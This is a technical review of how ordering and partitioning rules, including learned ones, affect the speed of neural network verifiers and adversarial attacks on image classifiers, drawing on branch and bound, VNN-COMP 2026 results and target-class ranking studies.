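# Learning-guided ordering and partitioning in neural network verification and adversarial example search

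## Neural network verification, adversarial search and the choices they leave open

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a given set. Much of the work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ only slightly from an ordinary input but that the network classifies differently. A verifier tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within an allowed change of a given input, and an attack tries to find one. A failed attack proves little about whether one exists. Bunel, Lu and colleagues stress in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2020) that a verifier has to show that no counterexample can exist, "and not simply that none could be found".

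The allowed region contains too many inputs to test one by one. A verifier therefore splits the problem into parts, bounds the network's behaviour on each part, and splits again wherever the bound is too weak. An attack needs a rule for where in the region to search. Both can spend most of their time on the wrong part, so the rules for splitting and for choosing what to try first strongly affect how long they take.

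### Classifiers, margins and local robustness

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. In this field, that function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is either on, passing a positive sum through unchanged, or off, outputting zero.

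Fixing the state of every neuron would reduce the network to a single linear formula, whose lowest value over a box of inputs would be easy to find. But N neurons allow up to 2^N combinations of states. Verifying such networks is NP-complete, as Swisa and Katz note in *Learning to Split* (2025), and the computing time can grow exponentially with network size.

A query is a question put to a verifier about whether a network keeps its answer over a given set of inputs. Most queries concern local robustness. Suppose the network assigns an input x to class c. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x contains every input x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. In an image, all pixels may therefore shift at once, each by up to ε. The network is locally robust at x if it assigns class c to every input in the ball. Typical radii are small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural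 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one benchmark in that year's edition of the annual competition between verifiers used radii of 2/255 and 8/255 for small colour photographs, which is two or eight steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

Write s(x′, k) for the score of class k on input x′. The margin against a wrong class t is

m(x′, t) = s(x′, c) − s(x′, t).

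If the margin is negative, t outscores the correct class and the network misclassifies x′. The network is robust exactly when the smallest margin over all wrong classes t and all inputs x′ in the ball is above zero.

This minimum is taken over both inputs and rival classes, and a verifier may handle the two separately. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels*, state as a proposition that a network is robust if and only if it is robust against each target class on its own. This holds because if class c loses anywhere, it loses to some particular rival. A ten-class problem thus becomes nine smaller ones. A verifier must solve all nine to certify the network, meaning to prove that no adversarial example exists, but a single adversarial example is enough to falsify it. The order of the classes therefore matters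 mostly when the network is not robust. The decomposition is optional, since Bunel and colleagues show how to attach an extra layer that combines all the inequalities into a single output, so that one query covers every class.

### Bounding the margin

A verifier cannot evaluate the margin at every point of the ball, so it computes a lower bound that holds over the whole ball. The crudest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each input with its range and pushes the ranges through the network. Wan and colleagues give an example in which the resulting range is too wide. Input a lies between 1 and 3 and input b between 2 and 4, two neurons compute 2a + b and a + 2b, and the output is the second minus the first. The neurons' ranges are 4 to 10 and 5 to 11, so interval arithmetic puts the output between −5 and 7. But an output of −5 would require a to be 3 in one neuron and 1 in the other.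 Keeping the formulas and inserting numbers only at the end simplifies the output to b − a, which lies between −1 and 3.

Formulas survive a ReLU neuron only if its state is known. Suppose the bounds computed so far place a neuron's incoming sum z between l and u. If l is at least zero the neuron is always on, and if u is at most zero it is always off. If l is negative and u positive, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier needs a substitute. The standard one, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, call the triangle relaxation, lets the neuron output any value v that satisfies three linear inequalities:

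v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, and v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This triangle contains every value that the real neuron can produce, along with many that it cannot. The relaxed network's lowest margin is therefore at or below the true one. If the lowest relaxed margin is positive, the network is certified. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the low point may depend on neuron values that no actual input produces. The relaxation makes the method faster but allows such false alarms. A verifier that stops here is called incomplete because it can certify a network but may also return "unknown".

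Solving the relaxed problem exactly requires a linear-programming solver, which is slow and hard to run in parallel. Xu and colleagues used a looser relaxation that replaces the triangle's two lower edges with a single line through zero, whose slope α can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Any such slope gives a safe bound, so a program can tune the slopes by gradient steps on a graphics processor to tighten the bound. Their verifier was around 30 times faster than a basic solver-based one on their benchmarks. The α in the name of the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, refers to these slopes.

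### Branch and bound

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, gives some idea of how far a program can get with only an attack and relaxations. It first runs a gradient attack, which moves the input step by step in the direction that lowers the margin, and then tries two relaxations. It never splits anything. Ladner and colleagues count 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs for SuperSimple among 3,373 queries, compared with 1,182 and 1,982 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor, but the winner's lead is overwhelmingly in proofs.

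Most of the stronger tools get those proofs by branch and bound. The idea is that a relaxation becomes tighter on a smaller problem, so a verifier that fails on the whole may succeed on the parts:

1. Put the whole query on a list of open subproblems.
2. Take one subproblem off the list and compute a lower bound on its margin from the relaxation.
3. If the bound is positive, discard the subproblem. It contains no adversarial example.
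4. Otherwise evaluate the real network at a candidate input, for instance the one where the relaxed margin is lowest. If the real margin is negative there, stop: this input is an adversarial example.
5. If the candidate was a false alarm, split the subproblem into parts that together cover it, add them to the list, and go back to step 2.

An empty list certifies the network. A query still open at the timeout counts as unsolved.

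There are two common ways to split. An input split cuts the region of inputs, usually by dividing the range of one coordinate in two. A neuron split creates two subproblems from an unstable neuron, one with the neuron on and the other with it off. In each subproblem, a straight line replaces the triangle. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a subproblem as a piece of the input region together with a list of neurons whose state is fixed.

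Input splits tighten the bounds in every layer at once and work well when the network has few inputs, but they scale badly to images. Bunel and colleagues point out that a rule that tries every coordinate requires a lot of computation when there are thousands, and that input splits are only a small share of the possible splits in a large network. PyRAT, which came third in VNN-COMP 2026, splits inputs on small networks and neurons on large ReLU networks.

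Xu and colleagues found that branch and bound is not a complete verifier if it relies only on fast bound propagation, because it may fail to settle some queries even with unlimited time. Several neuron splits together can require a combination of states that no input produces, and bound propagation does not detect the contradiction. The subproblem is empty, yet its bound may stay negative even after every neuron's state is fixed. Their verifier calls a linear-programming solver to catch these cases, but only when necessary.

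### A network with two neurons

Swisa and Katz use a network small enough to work through by hand. It has inputs x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = −ReLU(2·x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

Their query is whether y can be at most −0.5. Both neurons are unstable at the start, since 2·x1 ranges from −2 to 2 and x1 − x2 from −2 to 1.

Splitting the first neuron gives two halves. In the half where it is off, x1 is at most zero, so x1 − x2 is at most zero, the second neuron is also off, and y is 0 throughout. Any time spent on this half is wasted. In the half where the first neuron is on, the input (1, 1) gives y = −2, which answers the query. A verifier that searches this half first can skip the other. Splitting the input x1 at zero would produce the same two halves, because the first neuron depends only on x1. The relaxed network's output is lowest at (1, 1), so a verifier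 that tests this point first finishes without splitting, much as a quick attack would.

In the same network, y cannot reach 0.3, since it never exceeds 0. This time, however, the relaxation raises a false alarm. It allows y to rise to 2/3 at the input (0, 0), where the real output is 0, so the verifier has to split a neuron. If it splits the first neuron, the relaxation proves the property immediately in the "off" half but still allows y to reach 0.5 in the "on" half. That half needs a second split, which brings the total to five bound computations. If the verifier splits the second neuron first, the relaxation shows that y is at most 0 in both halves, and three computations are enough. Opening the halves in a different order would not reduce the number of computations, because the proof needs all of them.

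### Decisions left open, and rules for making them

The five steps leave open which subproblem the verifier takes from the list and how it splits that subproblem. Some of these decisions concern ordering, the sequence in which a program examines a given set of pieces. The verifier can check the target classes and open the subproblems in any order. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, criticise existing verifiers for processing subproblems in first-come, first-served order.

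The verifier must also decide how to partition the problem into pieces. It can split on a neuron, chosen from possibly thousands, or on an input coordinate, in which case it must also choose where to cut. Partitioning is also needed when the attacker may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of ways to choose five pixels from a 28 by 28 image at about 2.4 trillion. A verifier cannot check these one at a time, so it groups pixels into larger sets that together cover every possible choice of five, and it must decide how large to make the sets.

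A certificate is valid whatever rule produced the pieces, as long as the pieces cover the whole query and each bound is safe. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network on it. Machine learning is therefore unusually low-risk to use in verification, because a model's bad decisions slow the verifier down without making its results wrong.

The simplest rules are fixed formulas. For example, Bunel and colleagues' rule BaBSR roughly estimates how much splitting each unstable neuron would raise the lower bound, then splits the neuron with the highest estimate. Another of their rules splits input regions by halving the longest side.

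A trial simulation takes more computation per decision because the program tries several candidate splits, computes the resulting bounds, and keeps the best split. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) does this one level deep, on a shortlist from BaBSR. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, treat FSB as a special case of looking several splits ahead.

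Other rules come from a model trained on earlier queries. Swisa and Katz trained theirs for about two hours on roughly 5% of a benchmark's queries, then applied it to the rest. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) describes a policy, also trained in advance, that decides how to split the input region. Training is worthwhile only if enough similar queries follow. Davis and colleagues object that such models tend to be specific to their training data, which makes them hard to compare with general-purpose rules.

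The last possibility is to fit a model during the run itself, which is a form of active learning. In active learning, a learner chooses its own questions to an oracle, a source of correct answers (*Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models*, 2022). *BFBrain* (2023), which applies the method to a problem in physics, names three components: the oracle, whose answers take a lot of computation; a statistical model fitted to the answers so far; and a strategy that uses the model to pick the next question. In verification, the oracle is a call to the verifier or to the network, and the results of past calls are used to choose the next one. The model can be very simple. Deng and colleagues' verifier samples pixel sets of various sizes, records how often the bound succeeds and how long it takes, and picks the plan with the shortest predicted running time. Fukuda and colleagues' verifier keeps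 a running score for each branch of the search and updates it after every bound. Neither needs training beforehand, but the time spent on every sample counts toward the timeout.

Several of the leading methods do not learn their splitting decisions in either way. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, and Davis and colleagues identify FSB, which uses simulation, as the best splitting rule available in it. ACT, a tool whose search design draws partly on Fukuda and colleagues' method, came tenth of thirteen. The ranking compares whole programs that also differ in their bounds and engineering, so it cannot isolate the effect of search order. Isolating that effect requires experiments that change only the rule within a verifier, with the formulas and simulations as the baseline for learned rules.

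## What a good order can and cannot save

How much time a better rule can save depends on whether the network is robust. If it is not, examining the right piece first may let the verifier skip the rest. If it is, the verifier must check every piece, so reordering a fixed set of pieces saves no time. Shortening the proof requires a different partition, with fewer pieces or pieces that are easier to bound.

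Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, changed only the order of the subproblems. Their verifier found counterexamples faster than a first-come, first-served baseline but took about as long to certify.

### The best order for independent checks

Suppose a verifier has several checks to run, for instance one for each target class. Check i takes c_i seconds and finds an adversarial example with probability p_i, independently of the other checks. If it finds one, the verifier stops. If not, the verifier has settled that class and moves on. The expected total time is

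c_1 + (1 − p_1)·c_2 + (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)·c_3 + …

so each check contributes its own time multiplied by the chance that all earlier checks failed.

To find the best order, take two neighbouring checks X and Y and swap them. The swap does not affect the earlier checks, which run before either. It does not affect the later ones either, because the verifier reaches them only if both X and Y fail. Once the verifier arrives at the pair, the expected time for the two is

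- c_X + (1 − p_X)·c_Y with X first,
- c_Y + (1 − p_Y)·c_X with Y first.

*Pandora's Regret* (2026), which proposes scoring forecasts by the search effort they lead to, makes the same comparison. Checking X first is faster exactly when p_X/c_X is greater than p_Y/c_Y. If a check with a lower ratio comes directly before one with a higher ratio, swapping them shortens the expected time, so the best order runs from the highest p/c to the lowest. The review *Sequential testing problem* (2025) gives the same rule for any system in which one positive component is enough. The problem has several names, and *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) lists "pipelined filter ordering", "selection ordering" and "satisficing search".

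Here is an example with three checks:

| Check | Chance of success p | Time c | p/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 60 s | 0.008 |
| B | 0.3 | 10 s | 0.030 |
| C | 0.05 | 5 s | 0.010 |

The rule gives the order B, C, A, with an expected time of 10 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.7 × 0.95 × 60 = 53.4 seconds. Sorting by p alone gives A, B, C, which takes an expected 60 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 5 = 66.75 seconds. The rule puts A last, even though it is the most promising check, because it takes so long. Sorting by time alone, shortest first, gives C, B, A and an expected time of 54.4 seconds, so in this example knowing the times helps more than knowing the probabilities.

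A robust input takes 75 seconds in any order. All three checks fail with probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about one third, which lowers the average saving. On the other two thirds of inputs, the average time falls from 62.6 to 42.6 seconds. The rule therefore saves 20 seconds per query on inputs that have an adversarial example, 13 seconds over this whole mixture, and nothing on a benchmark of robust inputs.

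The probabilities have to be predicted, but the predictions need not be accurate as long as they put the ratios in the right order. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value for ordering. If a model put C's chance at 0.04, A would move ahead of C and the expected time would rise by only a third of a second. If it put B's chance at 0.05, B would go last and the expected time would rise to 66.75 seconds. *Pandora's Regret* similarly points out that two forecasts in classification can give the true class the same probability but require very different amounts of searching, because they rank the competing classes differently.

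### Where the assumptions fail

In practice, checks are seldom independent. Suppose C can succeed only on inputs where B also succeeds. If B fails, C will fail too, so the verifier should skip C and run A. This takes 52 seconds on average, while the fixed order B, C, A now takes 55.5. The verifier can adapt its order this way by revising the probabilities after each result, as active learning does.

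The ratio rule still holds under some kinds of dependence. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) derives it for finding the one faulty part in a broken system. When exactly one part is faulty, ruling out a part raises the probabilities of all the others by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

A verifier may also face limits on the order of its checks. It cannot bound a subproblem before splitting the parent, so an unpromising parent may be worth splitting to reach more promising subproblems below it. The same work credits Simon and Kadane (1975) with an algorithm for searches in which some checks must come before others. Verification is harder because a verifier cannot determine in advance what the subproblems below a parent will look like.

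Checking several pieces together can also take less time than checking them separately. A graphics processor can bound many pieces at once, and if it handles nine target classes in little more than the time for one, their order hardly matters. *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (2025) studies tests that cost less together than separately. Its algorithm looks for a batch with a low ratio of cost to the chance that the batch ends the search, which extends the p/c rule from single checks to groups.

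Many verifiers also run a quick attack first. Ordering should then use the probabilities of finding a counterexample after that attack has failed, which may be much lower. In VNN-COMP 2026, SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner without ever splitting, so many counterexamples can be found before the order matters.

The claim that order cannot shorten a proof assumes that settling one piece does not help settle the next. That assumption fails for NeuralSAT, a verifier that borrows techniques from logic solvers. When NeuralSAT refutes a subproblem, it identifies the combination of neuron states that caused the contradiction and records a clause that rules the combination out elsewhere. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example in which these clauses let NeuralSAT skip branches that an ordinary branch-and-bound verifier has to search.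 If one branch yields a more useful clause than another, visiting it early can shorten the proof. Order can also matter if the splitting rule depends on what has happened elsewhere in the search, because a different order then produces different pieces.

### Why a bad prediction does not make a proof wrong

A certificate requires that the pieces cover the whole allowed region and that each bound is safe. Neither requirement depends on how good a prediction is, so a poor prediction can at worst delay the answer past the timeout. Zhang and colleagues use this to show that their reordered search stays sound and complete, because it visits the subproblems in a new order but keeps all the conditions of the original proof.

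Faulty software can still break either premise, by losing a piece or by giving a false bound. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) address the first risk in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*. They study VERAPAK, a verifier that divides the input region into boxes and runs interchangeable verification and attack programs on them. They modelled its partitioning engine in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker.

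The engine takes a box, selects M of its dimensions (typically the widest first), and cuts each into d equal slices. A rectangle measuring 10 by 8, cut into four along both sides, becomes 16 smaller rectangles. Davis, Sha and colleagues proved three properties:

- **Termination.** The engine cannot go on splitting forever. Computer arithmetic has a smallest possible interval, which they take as 2^−149, so halving an interval of width 1 must stop after 149 steps.
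- **Coverage.** The engine produces exactly d^M boxes, all inside the original, and their volumes add up to the original volume.
- **Disjointness.** Two boxes share at most a boundary.

Together, the second and third properties rule out gaps. A gap is the dangerous error for a certificate because it could hide an adversarial example, whereas an overlap only makes the verifier repeat some work. The termination result rules out an endless loop but gives little indication of how long a user will wait. For an image with 784 pixels, it allows more than 116,000 successive halvings, and a search that deep could produce far more boxes than any computer could process.

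The proof assumes that the verification and attack programs are sound and that a sorting function from the NumPy library works as specified. It also uses exact real numbers, while VERAPAK runs in Python with rounded ones. To check whether the proved properties hold in the Python code, Davis, Sha and colleagues ran it on 100,000 generated boxes and found no violations. The tests had to tolerate small rounding differences, so they could have missed violations smaller than the tolerance.

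A learned rule could replace the widest-first choice of dimensions without invalidating the coverage argument, which holds for any list of distinct dimensions. If the rule also chose where to cut, the engine would need a new proof for slices of unequal width.

VERAPAK also has a different aim from most verifiers. It tries to label every part of the region safe or unsafe, so it continues after finding an adversarial example until it finishes or runs out of time. A good order therefore can't save time by letting the search stop early, even when the network is not robust.

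### When training pays for itself

Unlike a formula, a learned rule must first be trained. Suppose training takes T seconds and the rule reduces the average time per query from t_0 to t_1, where t_1 includes the time needed to run the model. The total time saved equals the training time after T/(t_0 − t_1) queries.

A verifier may make thousands of decisions in one query, so the time each one takes matters. Suppose each bound takes b seconds to compute, and the model adds e seconds per subproblem but reduces the number of subproblems from n_0 to n_1. The verifier saves time only if n_1·(b + e) is less than n_0·b. A rule that halves the number of subproblems therefore saves time only if making a decision is faster than computing a bound. The same condition applies to the extra bounds that a trial simulation computes.

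Swisa and Katz report enough figures to calculate a break-even point. They tested their learned splitting rule on ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They trained two models for about two hours each, one for safety properties and one for local robustness. The baseline with the lowest average time was Polarity, a formula that prefers neurons whose input range is evenly balanced around zero.

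| Queries | Average time, Polarity | Average time, learned rule | Queries to break even | Queries in the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 771 s | 693 s | 92 | 170 |
| Robustness | 349 s | 328 s | 351 | 2,970 |

Over the whole evaluation, the safety model saved about 3.7 hours, a modest gain for two hours of training, and the robustness model saved about 17 hours. A user with only fifty queries to run would spend more time training the safety model than it would save. These figures leave out the preliminary experiments in which Swisa and Katz chose the training settings.

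The break-even point also depends heavily on the baseline. Against Pseudo-Impact, a rule that tracks how much earlier splits on each neuron helped, the safety model would break even after about 11 queries. Swisa and Katz report time reductions ranging from 5.88% to 56.20%, and both extremes come from the same robustness model, the smaller against Polarity and the larger against Pseudo-Impact. The best available formula is therefore the right baseline for deciding whether to train a model.

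### How researchers measure the gain

Hard queries often time out, so nobody knows how long they would have taken. One convention is to average over solved queries only, which can favour a verifier that fails on the hard ones. Another is to average over all queries and count each timeout as the full time limit, as Swisa and Katz do with a one-hour limit.

The overall averages count each timeout as an hour. On the safety queries, Polarity timed out 27 times and the learned rule 23 times. Without the timeouts, Polarity averages about 237 seconds per solved query and the learned rule about 238. On the robustness queries, the figures are about 183 and 188 seconds. The whole saving in the overall average therefore comes from fewer timeouts. The saving is still real, because the learned rule's average includes hard queries that Polarity never finished, and some of those might have taken Polarity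 much longer than an hour. But these figures suggest that a user whose queries are all easy should expect little benefit.

A plot of how many queries each rule solves within any given time avoids the need to pick a single time limit. In Swisa and Katz's plot, the learned rule stays close to the best baseline on easy queries and does better on hard ones, which fits the averages. Such a plot does not show whether two rules solved the same queries, so Zhang and colleagues add a table of how many queries each verifier solved that another did not.

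A few very large speedups can raise the mean far above what a typical query gains. Across the queries in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the greedy version of their ordering method had a median speedup of 2.2 and a mean of 7.3. The largest speedup was 81 and the smallest was 0.02, which means that one query took about fifty times as long as before.

Time has to be measured directly, because a rule that takes more search steps can still be faster. Swisa and Katz's rule needed over 5% more iterations than Polarity on both sets of queries, yet its average time was lower.

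Counting certified and falsified queries separately is most informative because it shows whether a rule helps find proofs or counterexamples. The learned rule solved 22 more robustness queries than Polarity, 21 by proof and one by counterexample. This is the expected pattern for a rule that mainly guides partitioning, although this one also chooses which half of a split to examine first.

### The verification competition

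VNN-COMP has provided a common test every year since 2020. In the 2026 edition, Ladner and colleagues ran the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks, each a set of related queries with a time limit per query. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned nothing for a timeout, and lost 150 points for an incorrect result. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others received a proportional share, so small benchmarks counted as much as large ones.

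| Place | Tool | Score | Falsified | Certified | How it splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,182 | 1,982 | Branch and bound, including on functions other than ReLU |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,161 | 1,947 | Branch and bound on a graphics processor |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,093 | 1,586 | Inputs on small networks, neurons on large ReLU networks |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 998 | 1,639 | Neurons, with clauses learned from refuted branches |
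| 5 | NNV | 1,150 | 963 | 1,028 | Moves from loose to exact analysis |
| 6 | CORA | 1,056 | 898 | 878 | Inputs and neurons at the same time |

CORA falsified about three quarters as many queries as α,β-CROWN but certified fewer than half as many. Better partitioning is one possible reason for the larger gap in proofs, along with tighter bounds and faster code.

In their descriptions of the tools, the developers say little about how each one chooses a split. α,β-CROWN uses GenBaB to extend branch and bound to functions such as the sigmoid, and Zhang and colleagues used a version of the simulation rule FSB to choose neurons when they ran the tool. PyRAT uses heuristics such as ReCIPH to choose which input to split. Vibecheck's developers describe their branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new" but don't name its splitting rule. None of the six descriptions mentions a rule trained on earlier queries,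 though the NeuralSAT team cites its own 2026 paper on verification with reinforcement learning.

The competition scoring gives no bonus for speed, so a faster rule improves the score only when it lets the tool answer a query within the time limit. This can even reverse the best order, because the p/c rule minimises the expected time to an answer rather than maximising the chance of answering before the deadline. In the example with checks A, B and C, suppose the limit is 60 seconds. Starting with A gives a 50% chance of finding an adversarial example in time. Starting with B and C leaves only 45 seconds for A, which is not enough, so the chance falls to 33.5%.

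The mix of queries also limits what we can learn about ordering from the competition. For the benchmark of vision transformers, an architecture used for images, the α,β-CROWN team removed the images on which a strong attack had found an adversarial example, so a better search order can save almost nothing there. In a benchmark of larger image classifiers, the same team removed queries that a basic bound could prove and kept about 18% with known adversarial examples. TLL Verify Bench, a set of networks with only two inputs, is weighted towards queries that have counterexamples. A rule that finds adversarial examples sooner could therefore look valuable on TLL Verify Bench and useless on the vision transformer benchmark.

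## Which output class to check first

A query about a network with ten classes contains nine questions, one per target class. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it contains 999. The allowed change to an image can usually make the network mistake it for only a few of these classes. Checking those few first finds an adversarial example sooner, and quickly ruling out the others leaves less to prove.

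Researchers have ranked the classes by three quantities:

- the score of each class at the original input, which takes one evaluation of the network;
- the highest score each class could reach anywhere in the allowed region, which takes one bound computation;
- the estimated distance from the original input to the point where the class overtakes the correct one, which takes one gradient per class.

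An attack can check only the top few classes, though it may then miss an adversarial example. A verifier can skip a class only after proving that the network never outputs it in the allowed region.

### The score at the original input

The simplest guess is that the class with the second-highest score at the original input is the most likely to overtake the top class after a small change. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) uses this ranking by score in an attack called MultiTargeted, which targets one class at a time.

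Gowal and colleagues attack each wrong class separately because an ordinary gradient attack raises whichever wrong class currently scores highest, which can move the input in the wrong direction. Their example has a single number as input and two wrong classes. As the input increases, the first wrong class gains on the correct class but never overtakes it. The second overtakes the correct class near the lower end of the range. An ordinary attack that starts in the upper half follows the first class to the upper end and fails. With two random starts, the ordinary attack succeeds 75% of the time, whereas two attacks with one target each always succeed. They proved that one attack per class always finds the worst input if the network is linear over the allowed region. In a million trials on random linear classifiers with three classes, the ordinary attack with two starts succeeded on 96.16%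 of the inputs that had an adversarial example.

One attack per class takes too long on ImageNet, so Gowal and colleagues also tried attacking only the classes with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, attacking the top two classes beat an ordinary attack with the same amount of computation on three of four networks. On ImageNet, it did so on all three networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the ordinary attack did slightly better, which they attribute to the MNIST network being far from linear around the images.

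AutoAttack, the most widely used attack, also ranks classes by score. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* as a fixed set of four attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robustness. Two of the four attacks target the nine wrong classes with the highest scores at the original input, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. Fixing the number keeps the computing time from growing with the number of classes.

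Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version of their main gradient attack, APGD, left a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons, by up to 12 percentage points. Some of this difference may come from extra computation, since the targeted version ran nine times on each image and the untargeted version ran five times.

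Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, tested how many of these targets an attack needs. Their attack tries the classes in order of score and stops at the first success. The table compares it with attacking every wrong class. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Data set | Successes kept with the top 3 classes | Time, top 3 classes | Time, top 3 classes and stopping at the first success |
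|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.13% | 33.6% | 23.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.49% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| SVHN | 98.78% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

The times in the middle column almost exactly match the share of classes attacked, three of nine or three of 99. Leaving out the other classes produces this saving but loses about 1% of the successes. The further saving in the last column comes from the order in which the classes are attacked. On CIFAR-10, stopping early cut the remaining time by 30%. Gao and colleagues' attack succeeded on about 51% of the images there. If every success had come at the first class, the attack would have run once on those images and three times on the others, which would have saved 34%. Most successes must therefore have come at the highest-scoring class.

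Gao and colleagues also ranked the classes by their scores at an adversarial example instead of at the original input. This improved the results only slightly and took extra computation, so they recommend using the original input.

Targeting a poorly chosen class can work less well than targeting none. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) studies attacks that use only a network's output probabilities. One of these, SimBA, tries small changes to an image and keeps those that lower the probability of the correct class. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, it succeeded on 43% of images without a target and on 14% when aimed at a random wrong class. The paper's method runs the attack without a target for a few steps, then targets whichever wrong class has the highest probability. This raised SimBA's success rate to 70%, the same as when it was aimed at the class that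 the untargeted attack would eventually have reached.

The few exploratory steps added little. In a separate comparison, attacks succeeded 80% of the time with exploration and 79% when they committed to the top class at the original input. The method also did not help attacks that already track the strongest rival class at every step. On two networks trained to resist adversarial examples, it made no significant difference, because attacks on most images either succeeded within 100 steps or never did.

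### The range of reachable scores

The score at the original input does not depend on how large a change the attacker may make. Suppose one class scores 2 and can reach at most 3 anywhere in the allowed region, while another scores 1 but may reach 5. The second is arguably the greater threat. Wan and colleagues therefore rank the classes by an upper bound on their scores over the whole region, in five steps:

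1. Push the region through the network by symbolic interval propagation, which keeps each neuron's value as a pair of linear formulas in the inputs. Where a neuron is unstable, use a linear relaxation. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the score of every class.
2. Discard each class whose upper bound lies below the lower bound of the correct class.
3. Sort the remaining classes from the highest upper bound to the lowest.
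4. Call an existing verifier on each class in turn, and stop if it finds an adversarial example.
5. If no call finds one, report the network as robust if the verifier proved every class, and as unknown otherwise.

Step 2 is a proof, since the bounds are safe. It saves time on robust inputs too, which sorting alone cannot do.

The test can keep classes that never outscore the correct one, because it bounds the two scores separately. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, the correct class scores 5x + 3, and a rival scores 5x. The correct class always leads by 3, but its score ranges from −2 to 8 and the rival's from −5 to 5. Because these ranges overlap, the rival stays on the list. Bounding the difference between the scores would remove it.

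Wan and colleagues added their method to three verifiers and ran them on the first 100 MNIST test images. MipVerify translates the query into an optimisation problem with whole-number variables and solves it exactly. DeepZ is incomplete and only computes bounds. Neurify computes bounds and refines them a limited number of times. The table gives the results for the smallest network, which has two hidden layers of 24 neurons and classifies 99 of the images correctly. The radius is in brightness steps on a scale from 0 to 255, and the times with their method include sorting.

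| Radius | Robust images, of 99 | MipVerify, original time | MipVerify, new time | Time saved, MipVerify | Time saved, DeepZ | Time saved, Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 84.2 s | 2.3 s | 97% | 84% | 80% |
| 3 | 93 | 275.5 s | 71.0 s | 74% | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 85 | 526.8 s | 348.5 s | 34% | 14% | 6% |
| 7 | 53 | 764.9 s | 692.7 s | 9% | −15% | 12% |
| 9 | 37 | 996.5 s | 972.1 s | 2% | 1% | 4% |
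| 11 | 19 | 1,217.5 s | 1,211.3 s | 1% | −14% | 19% |

The "36X speedup" in the abstract matches MipVerify's result at radius 1, where the time fell from 84.2 seconds to 2.3. At that radius, 96 of the 99 images are robust, so a good order could help on only three. For order to explain the speedup, those three images would have to account for 97% of the original time. It is much more likely that discarding removed most of the work on the robust images.

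DeepZ's results also suggest that the savings come mainly from dropping classes rather than from ordering them. DeepZ can certify but cannot produce an adversarial example, so the procedure never stops early and the order of the classes makes no difference. It still saved 84% of its time at radius 1. At radius 11, 80 of the 99 images have an adversarial example, so a good order should help most there, but MipVerify saved only 1%. Wan and colleagues explain that a larger radius leaves more classes within reach, so fewer can be dropped.

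The results do not include separate times for robust and non-robust images. The experiments also compare the original verifier only with the whole new procedure, and no run checks the classes in random order or in order of score. They therefore support discarding but provide little evidence that the ranking itself saves time.

The gains were less consistent on larger networks. With two layers of 100 neurons, MipVerify saved 94% at radius 1 and 8% at radius 5, but at larger radii both versions exceeded the three-hour limit. With five layers of 100 neurons, it saved 28% at radius 1 and ran out of time at every larger radius. Neurify became up to 24% slower in nine of the 18 combinations of network and radius. This may be because separate calls cannot reuse one another's intermediate results, an explanation Wan and colleagues suggest for DeepZ.

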